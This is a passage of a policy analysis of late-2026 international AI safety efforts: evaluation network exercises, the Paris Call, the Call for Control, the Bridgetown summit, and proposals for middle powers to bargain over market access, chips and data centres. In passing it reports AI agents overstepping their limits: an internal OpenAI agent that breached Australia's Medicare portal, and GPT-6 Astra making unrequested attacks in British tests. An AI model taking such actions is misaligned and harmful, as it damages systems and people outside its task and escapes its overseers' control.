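Llama 3.1 405B was the closest of the named models to the frontier. It exceeded the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the institutes tested it on maths and reading and did not look for dangerous capabilities. Gemma 2 27B had a fifteenth as many parameters as Llama. Seah and colleagues don't name the 2025 agents, so outsiders can't tell how close those agents were to the frontier.

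None of the reports describes access to a model before its release. The models they name were already public, as were the two in the 2025 hacking tests. Digital Watch reports that in 2024 Britain and the United States jointly tested the biological, cyber and software capabilities of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. That testing was not part of the network's exercises.

The full reports on the second and third exercises came out as papers in January 2026, but the tests were finished by July 2025. The network doesn't appear to have published a fourth exercise. The three exercises can't have covered Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra, and their scores are now only of historical interest.

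Vij and colleagues offer developers some lessons, such as training and testing models on material written in each language rather than only in English. But the reports don't record any developer changing a model because of the exercises. They also hide which model got which safety score, so customers couldn't use them to choose a safer model, and developers with poor results faced little risk of public embarrassment.

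The shared materials may prove more useful than the scores. Members translated more than 6,000 requests for the second exercise and put the datasets on Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit, where others can use them to test newer models.

### The role in the Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026, a declaration by governments, companies and researchers, would give the network a larger task. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, reports that the signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of advanced models. The framework would draw on existing mechanisms and the network's work, but the reported commitment does not put the network in charge. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository.

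The evaluations would concentrate on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, and on loss of control. The network has run joint hacking tests, but none of its three exercises measured whether a model helps people make CBRN weapons or whether it can escape control. Members would need to develop those tests together, probably starting from the British institute's work. The public repository would also need to record the settings and grader used for each result. Otherwise it could list scores of 89.9 and 96.4 percent for the same model without explaining the difference.

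Speed would also be a problem, because evaluators with early access to a frontier model often have only days, and the second exercise could have produced up to about 14,000 answers for people to read. The network could translate the questions and train the annotators before a model arrives, and have people check a sample of the grader's verdicts instead of every answer. This would need permanent staff and a budget, which volunteers from national institutes can't easily replace.

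Even with staff and a method, the network would depend on its members and the developers for access. Its members would also need to agree on who may see the sensitive results that don't go into the repository. Britain, the network's coordinator, plans to limit international sharing under its cyber bill. Those limits would exclude Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, though they might not apply to the institute's own test results.

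## The declarations of late 2026: who signed and what they ask for

Between 21 September and 23 November 2026, governments issued three appeals on frontier AI. Finland and Norway led the first, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. France led the second, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies also signed. The United Nations (UN) and Barbados issued the third at the end of a summit in Bridgetown. It asks for talks on a shared way to manage AI risks. None is legally binding.

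### The Call for Control

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched their appeal on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The original text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 names under it. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and so did the president of the European Commission, so the 22 represented 20 countries and the Commission. They made three demands:

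1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

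The first demand, for mandatory testing, is addressed to companies, which can promise to test their models, but only a legislature can make testing mandatory. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, whose AI Act already requires developers to evaluate their most capable models. Most of the other 12 were asking companies to do something they had not required at home. South Africa's president signed, for example, although Schwab and colleagues had found nothing in his country's rules on any of the four subjects they examined.

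The third demand leaves the hardest decisions for later. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the leaders neither created an agency nor defined the thresholds. One threshold might be the ability to carry out a long cyberattack unaided, which Claude Mythos Preview did in only some of its British test runs. States would therefore have to decide how many successes were enough, who should run the test and what to do once they had met.

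The demand for shared incident reports soon looked awkward for Anthony Albanese, an original signatory. The text appeared two days after his office learned that an OpenAI agent had breached Australia's Medicare portal and a few days before he told the public.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India and South Korea did not sign at the launch, nor did any country in Latin America or the Caribbean. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* cites Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, as saying that the signatories had grown to 32 states and the Commission by the eve of the Bridgetown summit.

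### What developers and governments promised in Paris

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people, some in Paris and many by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft among them. The French presidency called the resulting declaration the first to gather companies' commitments to a coordinated international response, ABC Color reports. That description is generous because developers had already made joint commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, which the signatories in Paris cited as groundwork along with the Call for Control.

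The full text, published as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), sets out separate duties for developers and governments. Developers commit to:

- disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks
- support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"
- build ways to shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use
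- work towards clear internal governance with independent oversight.

The developers chose weaker verbs on other matters. They "acknowledge" the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, for instance by abliteration (editing an open model's weights so that it stops refusing requests). They "recognize the importance" of monitoring new capabilities in real time and protecting researchers who report problems inside the company.

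Governments commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers, but they only "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

Governments, developers and researchers also jointly promise to build a common framework for evaluation, drawing on the International Network's work, and to set up early warning systems. They see value in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", and will explore whether they need a new mechanism for this. "Precursor signals" could cover near misses, which British ministers have so far left to voluntary reporting.

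The most useful addition is the coverage of training and internal use. The agent that opened the Medicare files was an internal one being tested, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such cases. But a shutdown mechanism would help only if someone noticed the breach, and OpenAI took weeks to notice. It also couldn't shut down copies of an open-weight model that other people already run.

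The clause on outside evaluation changes less. Developers will support such evaluation in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under the September arrangements, the White House could have British testers wait until American officials had finished. The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but the effect of this promise depends on whether a country has such standards. The EU already places detailed duties on developers, while Canada has a voluntary code.

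### Who has signed the Paris Call

The first lists of signatories don't match. The Canadian prime minister's office named Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits one of the companies, the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

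The nine companies on both lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Not all of them are frontier developers. Black Forest Labs, for example, makes image models, and Synthesia makes video-generation software. Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and no Chinese company was on either list. Four research and civil society groups also supported the text, including LawZero, the safety organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio.

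Gill later counted 17 states and 10 developers. According to dpa-AFX, Macron spoke on 23 November of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and said that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles. The counts may differ because of late signatures, or because Macron counted leaders instead of countries.

### What small states sought in Bridgetown

Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so it could not influence a frontier developer by closing its market. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted the summit of 23 November with António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. They did not plan to negotiate an agreement. Gill said the framework they had in mind was a structure within which each country could build its own safety arrangements, not a treaty or a regulation.

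In his speech, Guterres asked UN members to develop a framework with independent oversight "within the next year", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He closed with a more modest call for them to "begin discussions". The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries to implement them, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*.

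Mottley complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. Many also lack the people to deal with an attack. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill told Goldberg that he wanted the summit to look beyond frontier models, because AI can do harm wherever people deploy it without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions.

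Language is one of those conditions. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. A Barbadian health service would want to know this before buying an AI assistant for patients, and tests in London are unlikely to reveal it.

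Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity with about $3 billion in initial pledges. That amount would pay for an institute the size of Britain's for more than 30 years, but the fund is meant to serve developing countries generally and to cover much more than testing. The hosts named no donors in their closing statement. Participants also discussed letting countries in the same region share processors, but this is still only an idea.

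Mottley also agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have an off switch to cut access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale.

The switch and liability address different dangers. A switch would help if a model that the Barbadian government had bought began to misbehave. It would do little against an agent that a company was testing in California, because nobody in Barbados would have bought it and cutting off local customers wouldn't stop it. Liability could at least pay for the damage, and might give the company a reason to monitor its tests more closely. But neither is among the items listed for the framework. The Paris signatories came closer to what Mottley wanted on liability, though they didn't promise any particular law. They left the developer in control of the shutdown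 mechanism, while she wants the customer to control one.

The table compares the three appeals.

| | Call for Control | Paris Call | Bridgetown call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories by region | At launch: 11 European countries and the European Commission, 3 in Asia and Oceania, 2 African, 2 Gulf, Canada, Türkiye; 32 states by late November | On 10 November: 5 European countries, Bahrain, Canada, Japan, Sierra Leone; 17 states by late November | None; the UN and Barbados issued it |
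| Role of companies | Asked to adopt safety protocols | Signed and made commitments | Took part in the summit |
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, with independent evaluation | Independent evaluation where "appropriate"; common framework | Common approaches; independent evaluation of advanced models |
| Incident reporting | Shared reports of serious incidents | Timely sharing of serious incidents and warning signs | Cross-border reports of serious incidents |
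| Institution proposed | International institution, to be explored | Possible cooperation mechanism | Framework with independent oversight |
| Timetable | None | None | One year, in Guterres's speech |
| Sanctions | None | None | None |

### Why governments signed one text and not another

The United States gave the plainest reason for staying out. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme to control for the artificial intelligence" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still joined the Paris meeting, and Washington planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown. Trump also persuaded American technology companies to accept a voluntary safety code in September. He seems to object more to foreign control over American developers than to voluntary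 commitments by them.

*Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026) describes Britain as "noticeably absent" from the Call for Control. Yet Andy Burnham promised British leadership on a global agreement in his own speech to the General Assembly. After the Paris meeting he offered the British institute's expertise and said he would put AI at the forefront of his G20 presidency, according to *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026). Britain may have stayed out of the Call because Burnham wants to broker an agreement that includes Washington, which would be harder if he had already signed an appeal for a new UN institution in the week Trump denounced the idea. He may also have wanted to keep the initiative for himself.

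Macron did not appear to disagree with the Call's aims. The day before its launch, he met the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney. Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech* reported that, according to Carney's office, the two agreed that leading AI nations "must collaborate" on governance. Seven weeks later, France cited the Call approvingly in its own declaration. The obvious difference is that Macron had developers present, including the French company Mistral AI, and the text they signed makes lighter demands on them than the Call does.

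Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that countries should share more expertise on assessing risks but could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her position fits the Paris text, which leaves standards to national authorities. A demand for mandatory testing would fit less well with Japan's reliance on guidance.

India was not among the first signatories of either declaration. It prefers sector regulators to a general AI law, so signing either one would have been a change of course. This explanation is inferred from India's policy, and the government has not given it as a reason.

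Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway were among the first signatories of both declarations. Signing both doesn't always mean taking a leading role. Canada could do so without changing any law, and when reporters asked its AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether the country was leading the international effort, he pointed to plans for domestic rules on chatbots and to $150 million for Bengio's research.

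### Do broad declarations lead to binding rules?

The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA) said the Paris Call was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories agreed on no shared risk limits. A developer that honoured the Paris Call would disclose a risk like GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks in British tests. But the signatories did not set an attack rate at which developers should withhold a model, so one company could withhold a model with a rate of 5 percent while a competitor released one with a rate of 30 percent.

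CeSIA has wanted such limits since at least September 2025, when its director, Charbel Segerie, helped launch an appeal by more than 200 people and 70 organisations for a binding agreement on "red lines" that AI must never cross. According to ABC Color's *Premios Nobel y científicos piden una institución internacional para poner límites* (2025), the signatories wanted developers to prove that a system is safe before selling it, as makers of medicines must.

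Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticised a different omission, telling Global News that he had nothing against the Paris Call's contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

Supporters of broad texts can answer that governments need some agreement before they can write binding rules, and that a demanding first draft would have driven signatories away. Chatham House takes a similar view of the Call for Control. It describes the text as just a call to action, but also as a promising sign that middle powers are building the networks they need to coordinate.

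The record supports both sides. In Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Fourteen months later, the EU's Code of Practice included much the same commitment for its signatories, and the AI Office can now question them about it. But the EU had agreed on the AI Act before the Seoul summit, so the voluntary promise helped specify the details of a duty that legislators had created separately. By contrast, Britain has never turned the promise of access that developers made at Bletchley Park into law.

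Long talks don't guarantee a treaty either. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on one, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit they extended the negotiations until 2028.

The argument for broad texts is therefore strongest where a parliament is already working on a law. Australia has promised a bill for 2027 and could include the Call's demands for independent evaluation and incident reports. In a country with no bill in preparation, the signature of a prime minister who may soon leave office is weak evidence that a law will follow.

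### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN already has two bodies for AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every government a place to discuss it. Neither can examine a developer's model without permission or order a company to do anything.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres said the panel would supply the evidence and the Dialogue should give the world direction. According to the United Nations, he put safety first among his priorities and argued that it "travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility.

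Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. The Dialogue has therefore widened participation considerably. But its many governments have very different needs, so they will probably take longer to agree on a difficult test than ten institutes that already work together.

The panel could be useful sooner if governments wanted to define the capability thresholds in the Call for Control, because they could ask the panel's members which abilities evaluators can measure reliably. The panel would still need results from laboratories with access to frontier models, and the developers and the US government largely control that access.

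### The talks between Washington and Beijing

After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue between the two countries on the most advanced systems, Axios reported. Middle powers are not included in either.

An agreement between the United States and China could restrain frontier developers more effectively than any of the autumn's declarations, because the developers are subject to the two countries' laws. It might not help other countries, though. If an American AI agent hacked a hospital in Nairobi, the incident channel would give Kenya no right to be told, and the two governments might treat the details as secret.

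Gill and his co-author Renata Dwan have pointed out that the United States and China stayed out of earlier central safety initiatives. Neither had publicly committed to the Bridgetown framework by the end of the summit. Guterres has little time to press them, since he leaves office at the end of December 2026. He has said he will advise his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*.

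### Decisions due in 2027

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in Miami in December 2026. Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree on what he calls a Manchester Compact when they meet in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. International Business Times UK reports that the compact would cover transparency, independent assessment, preserving people's ability to detect problems in AI systems and intervene, and spreading the benefits of AI in fields such as medicine.

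Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that an unnamed senior figure familiar with the British discussions called the approach almost a "coalition of the willing". But the G20 normally works by consensus, and only eight of its 19 member countries were on the first lists of the Call for Control or the Paris Call. The other eleven include the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Korea. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs Washington and Beijing on board. Without them, Burnham might get a stronger text, but it would lack the backing of the two governments with the most power over frontier developers.

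The Geneva summit comes first, on 21 and 22 June. Switzerland was not among the first signatories of either declaration, which may help it act as a neutral host. The summit would be a natural place to settle the reporting formats and incident categories left open in Paris. The UN's Global Dialogue is also due to hold its second session in New York in 2027. Guterres's one-year target for a risk framework falls in late November, within days of the Manchester summit. Officials could coordinate the two, or use each as an excuse to delay the other.

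Burnham has said that the world can't wait until November 2027, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. Politico nevertheless expected him to avoid a major push in Miami and begin with private talks. The most immediate step is a set of international technical standards, which Britain's institute is expected to propose before the Miami meeting. Other institutes could start using them without waiting for the leaders to agree.

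## Proposals to bargain together: markets, supply chains and data centres

The declarations of late 2026 carry no sanctions, so a developer that ignores them loses little beyond goodwill. Several writers want middle powers to change that by bargaining as a group. They could close their combined market to developers that refuse testing, hold back equipment that chipmakers need, or offer sites for data centres in return for access to models.

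At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, an AI policy adviser said "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. One country can't bargain alone, so Canada would need a coalition to give such a demand any weight. That same week, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI, although the US is the country a group of middle powers would mostly have to bargain with.

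### Closing a combined market

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr made the market proposal in an October 2026 column, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. They want a group of countries to open their markets only to developers that accept independent audits and testing before deployment. Their candidates for the group include India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. In November, President Macron suggested that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call. His condition is similar but easier to satisfy, because a company can accept principles without passing a test.

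Each member would pass a law setting the same condition for access to its market. A developer would submit its model to an evaluator that all the members trust, and one good result would be enough for every market. A developer that refused would be shut out of them all, so it would lose more than under separate national laws, and complying would also be easier.

A developer that cares only about money complies if

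cost of complying < profit from the market × chance that the ban holds

The following example is hypothetical, and every figure in it is an assumption.

- **Profit:** The developer earns $40 billion a year worldwide and keeps half after paying to run the model for its customers. Training costs don't count, because it has already spent that money.
- **Markets:** One mid-sized country provides $100 million of the $20 billion profit, and a coalition provides $4 billion.
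- **Testing and audits:** These cost $30 million a year. For comparison, AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI, wants $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.
- **Delay:** The developer may not release a model anywhere until the tests are finished. This holds up two launches a year by four weeks each, and rivals take a tenth of its profit during those eight weeks.
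- **Retaliation:** The US threatens tariffs against the countries, and the developer concludes that the ban has only a 10 percent chance of holding.
- **Switching:** A quarter of the developer's business in the country or coalition moves to open-weight models, whether or not it complies.

The table adds these complications one at a time, in millions of dollars a year.

| Complications included | Country: cost of complying | Country: expected loss from refusing | Coalition: cost of complying | Coalition: expected loss from refusing |
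|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and audits only | 30 | 100 | 30 | 4,000 |
| Plus delay | 338 | 100 | 338 | 4,000 |
| Plus retaliation | 338 | 10 | 338 | 400 |
| Plus switching | 337 | 7.5 | 322 | 300 |

Even a single country can get the developer to comply if the audit fee is the only cost. Delay costs far more, about $308 million, because it affects sales everywhere. With that added cost, the developer would rather leave the single country, but it would still comply with the coalition. Once the threat of retaliation has weakened the ban and some customers have switched, the developer would refuse the coalition too, though by a narrow margin.

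With every complication included, the coalition would succeed if the developer thought the ban had at least an 11 percent chance of holding. That seems achievable, but the threshold depends heavily on how much the delay would cost the developer. If rivals took half the developer's profit during the wait instead of a tenth, the threshold would rise to about 50 percent. A rule that covered every developer would help, because rivals would have to wait as well.

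The coalition could instead require the tests only before release in its own markets. Complying would then cost about $76 million, well below the $300 million at stake. But the developer could release the model elsewhere in the meantime, and an AI agent doesn't have to be on sale in a country to attack computers there. The members would have to choose between this demand, which developers would probably accept, and one that protects people better.

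Cost doesn't always determine whether a developer meets a country's demand. If the US government forbids a developer to hand over a model, as it did for a time with Britain's testers, the developer can't comply at any reasonable cost. A developer might also refuse a demand that would cost little to meet because it wants to discourage other countries from making demands of their own.

Switching to another model affects the governments threatening a ban as well as the developer. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that countries can get Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier very cheaply. Users with a decent substitute will put up with a ban for longer, which makes the threat of one more believable. But if the substitute hasn't passed the tests either, the coalition loses access to a model without making anyone safer.

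### Holding back machines and memory

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) says this gives the Netherlands bargaining power, and treats Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC as similarly valuable. Japan and South Korea supply materials, memory and production equipment that the American industry also needs.

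If the Netherlands refused export licences for ASML's machines, chipmakers would struggle to expand, Nvidia would eventually get fewer processors, and American developers would have less computing power for later models. The processors already in their data centres would keep working, so the pressure would build slowly and would not affect a model due for release next month. ASML would lose sales immediately, and TSMC would suffer before OpenAI did, so a coalition would hurt some of its own members first.

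Washington could also respond within the same supply chain, because its export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Leicht accepts that countries in the supply chain have leverage but says using it would be "economically suicidal". Brookings similarly advises against using these positions to apply pressure, and hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint on both sides.

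Offering a trade would be less dangerous than making a threat. Chatham House recommends that countries offer their specialised capabilities to frontier companies in return for guaranteed long-term access to models. The research group Forethought discusses a similar bargain between governments, in which allies keep supplying chips and the US keeps supplying frontier AI. But the US might stop honouring the bargain once its AI was powerful enough that it no longer needed the allies' supplies.

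Forethought suggests "kill switches" that would let the allies destroy American data centres if they lost access. Leicht describes a related proposal by the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, under which middle powers would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He calls it "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" and points out that each member could gain a lot by deserting the others. An ally of the United States is very unlikely to adopt either plan, so its threats would probably not be credible enough to give it leverage.

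Countries can also lose a useful position when foreign firms buy their companies. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss, though at the time it looked like a sign of confidence in British AI. The think tank wants governments to have the power to block such sales.

### Trading data centres for models

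Leicht prefers a bargain based on computing capacity. A middle power would build data centres quickly and rent them to American AI companies, which need more machines to run their models. In return, the companies would promise to sell in the host country any model they sell in the US. He wants governments to make these deals with companies instead of with Washington. The companies would then have expensive facilities to protect, and so a reason to lobby the US government if it tried to cut off the host.

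The United Arab Emirates has the best-known arrangement of this kind. It offered money, energy and land, and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme. Chatham House says the country gained access to advanced models but now depends on the US staying willing to supply them.

France has big plans for data centres but much less capacity to bargain with at present. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank planned to spend up to €75 billion on data centres there. According to Enikos, Macron said in December 2026 that France had reserved 25 gigawatts of electrical power for such projects, but it had only 0.9 gigawatts installed at the end of 2025.

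A hosting deal would have to protect the host's access to models against export controls like those of June 2026. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone under those controls because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that businesses using the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, because the order bound the supplier of the model and not the platform. A data centre on the host's own soil would therefore not have preserved its access.

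A promise of equal access wouldn't have helped either, since American customers couldn't use the models. Later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. Lawyers could argue for months over whether such a limited release counted as being on sale in the US. A better clause would name the users who matter most. For example, it could give the host's cybersecurity agency access to a model on the day the first American company other than the developer gets it.

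Even that clause couldn't make a company break American law, though it could let the host rent the processors to somebody else during a ban, which would give the company a stronger reason to lobby. But in *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the US government to tighten its control over frontier AI whatever anyone does, so he can't be very confident that lobbying will work.

A host's bargaining power also grows once a data centre is built, because the developer can't move it, although a host that then changed the terms would discourage future investors. Before construction, a developer can play countries off against one another. Several countries could avoid undercutting one another by agreeing on minimum terms in advance. Those terms could include testing by the host's AI safety institute, which Leicht's proposal leaves out. Without that testing, the host would get to use frontier models but gain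 no oversight of them.

### Leicht's objection to restraint from outside

Leicht supports bargaining for access but thinks that bargaining to restrain American developers fails and weakens the countries that try it.

He argues that rules with effects abroad work best the first time, when officials can write them quietly and companies adapt before politicians take much notice. The EU's data protection law benefited from these conditions. AI now gets far more political attention, the US government watches closely for foreign rules that bind its companies, and European governments fear retaliation. He expects even less from the UN, which has no real authority if a major power objects.

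In his view, the harm comes when a country uses its limited influence in Washington to make AI safer for everybody, which leaves less for its own needs. Its safety advocates then seem to put the world ahead of their compatriots, and they lose influence over work they could do well, such as preparing for criminal misuse of AI. American advocates suffer too, because opponents can dismiss their proposals as European. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers should compete at adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

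Leicht thinks middle powers might later regain influence over AI development if they first became stronger by pursuing their own interests. He also advises Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals of about $10 million on both building leverage and using it to make AI safer.

### The replies and the evidence

Brookings and Chatham House don't mention Leicht, but their arguments are relevant to his. Brookings says that access to the European market "has changed the behavior of large U.S. technology companies", which contradicts the strongest version of his claim. But it gives no example involving a frontier model, and like Leicht, it says Europe has relied too much on regulation and built too little.

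Brookings also expects Washington to resist even a carefully framed coalition. The US could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use security relationships to discourage members. The State Department has drafted a letter, reported in August, telling countries they can't combine Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send it. Japan, South Korea and the EU belong to Pax Silica, so a broad reading of the letter could force them to choose between that group and the coalition. Brookings suggests that members prepare for pressure by stockpiling processors, using several suppliers and choosing software that can move between clouds.

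Chatham House argues that acting together makes it harder for a superpower to isolate one country, and that this works best when members face a common threat, trust one another and can enforce discipline. Leicht's point about desertion is strong where those conditions are missing. In another study, which Schwab and colleagues review, Chatham House expects meaningful global coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. The attacks of 2026 crossed borders, but they may have done too little damage to unite governments.

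Schwab and colleagues reply to Leicht that most of these countries have "already made the pivot" he recommends, because their rules cover the use of AI far more often than its development. His criticism therefore applies to only a few laws, mainly in the EU and South Korea. They also cite Hodes (2026) for the view that several large economies with matching requirements would change developers' incentives wherever the developers were based, though their survey of legal texts can't confirm this.

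Four parts of the dispute are empirical.

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Developers won't change their conduct for a foreign market | Google changed its search results in Europe and Meta changed how it used Brazilians' data. No foreign regulator has yet ordered a change to a frontier model. |
| Washington will step in when foreign rules become costly | It has restricted foreign access to models on security grounds, but the EU hasn't yet issued a costly AI order for it to oppose. |
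| Foreign pressure turns Americans against AI safety | Four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want safety rules even if these slow development. The figures don't show what they think of foreign rules. |
| Bargaining for safety costs a country other benefits | Plausible, but none of these writers measures it. |

The polling figures come from Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, which also reports that the Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes, so Congress might be unable to stop President Trump from retaliating against a coalition.

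On this evidence, Leicht is wrong if he means that foreign markets never influence American technology companies. He may be right about frontier models, but nobody has tried hard enough to find out. His point about priorities depends partly on how much a country should sacrifice for other people's safety, which is a question of values that evidence can't settle. He probably draws the line between national and global interests too sharply. For example, an Australian rule that made OpenAI monitor its agents would protect Australia's Medicare system as well as help the rest of the world.

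### What each bargain would require

All three proposals need the same four things, in different forms.

| Requirement | Market access | Supply chain | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common legal trigger | One definition of the models covered | An agreed event that stops exports | A contract that defines equal access |
| Mutually accepted tests | One result valid in every market | Proof that developers have met the demand | Proof that the host gets the same model as US customers |
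| A way to share losses | Help for members hit by tariffs | Compensation for equipment makers and chipmakers | Payment for idle data centres |
| Willingness to forgo a model | Essential, since the threat is a ban | Needed if the US answers by cutting access | Needed if the host has to end the deal |

There is no common trigger yet. South Korea's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model falls between the two. The other countries on LaForge and Orr's list have no such threshold in force. There is more agreement about what developers should do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds four measures that recur in American and foreign legislation, including a duty to adopt a safety framework and keep it up to date. Governments already have export licensing systems, but no coalition has agreed to tie licences to AI safety.

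Mutually accepted tests are only partly in place. The International Network has run joint exercises, but its members haven't agreed to treat one another's results as legally valid. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* proposes a system in which evaluators and regulators give one another safety assurances across borders, but acknowledges that no state can create it alone. A data-centre deal would also need a test of whether the host country's version of a model was as capable as the American version, because a company could nominally keep its promise by supplying a weaker model under the same name.

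No coalition has a way to share losses, so Washington could break one up by punishing its most exposed member. Suppose US tariffs cost the Netherlands €2 billion a year. If ten members split that loss equally, the Dutch share would fall to €200 million. Brookings suggests that an industrial coalition should give members benefits in proportion to their contributions and let a large majority approve major spending, so that no single country could block it. But even the EU needs unanimity to change its long-term budget.

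Willingness to forgo a model is the hardest requirement to judge in advance. An EU official has already admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms. *Sovereign by necessity?* cautions that attackers will have models close to the frontier either way, so a country without the best ones may be worse at defending itself. A ban could exempt cybersecurity agencies, but the developer might decline to serve only them.

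Governments could begin with their own purchases, since refusing to buy a model would harm them less than banning it. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, according to Brookings, though only a small part of that can be on AI. Japan already asks suppliers of generative AI for evidence about their systems, and Schwab and colleagues note that such a condition applies regardless of where a model comes from. Several governments could ask for the same evidence. A developer that refused would lose public contracts but keep its private customers, so it would face less pressure than under a ban.

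## Proposals to build together: shared evaluators, an international agency and a joint laboratory

Market bans, export licences and hosting deals would work better with test results that every member accepts, but no institution yet produces such results. In September 2026 the EU's Ursula von der Leyen said she wanted to "team up on model evaluation, verification, early warning, AI security" with countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). That could range from swapping software to running a laboratory together. Other proposals go further and call for an international agency with inspectors or a frontier model that middle powers would train themselves.

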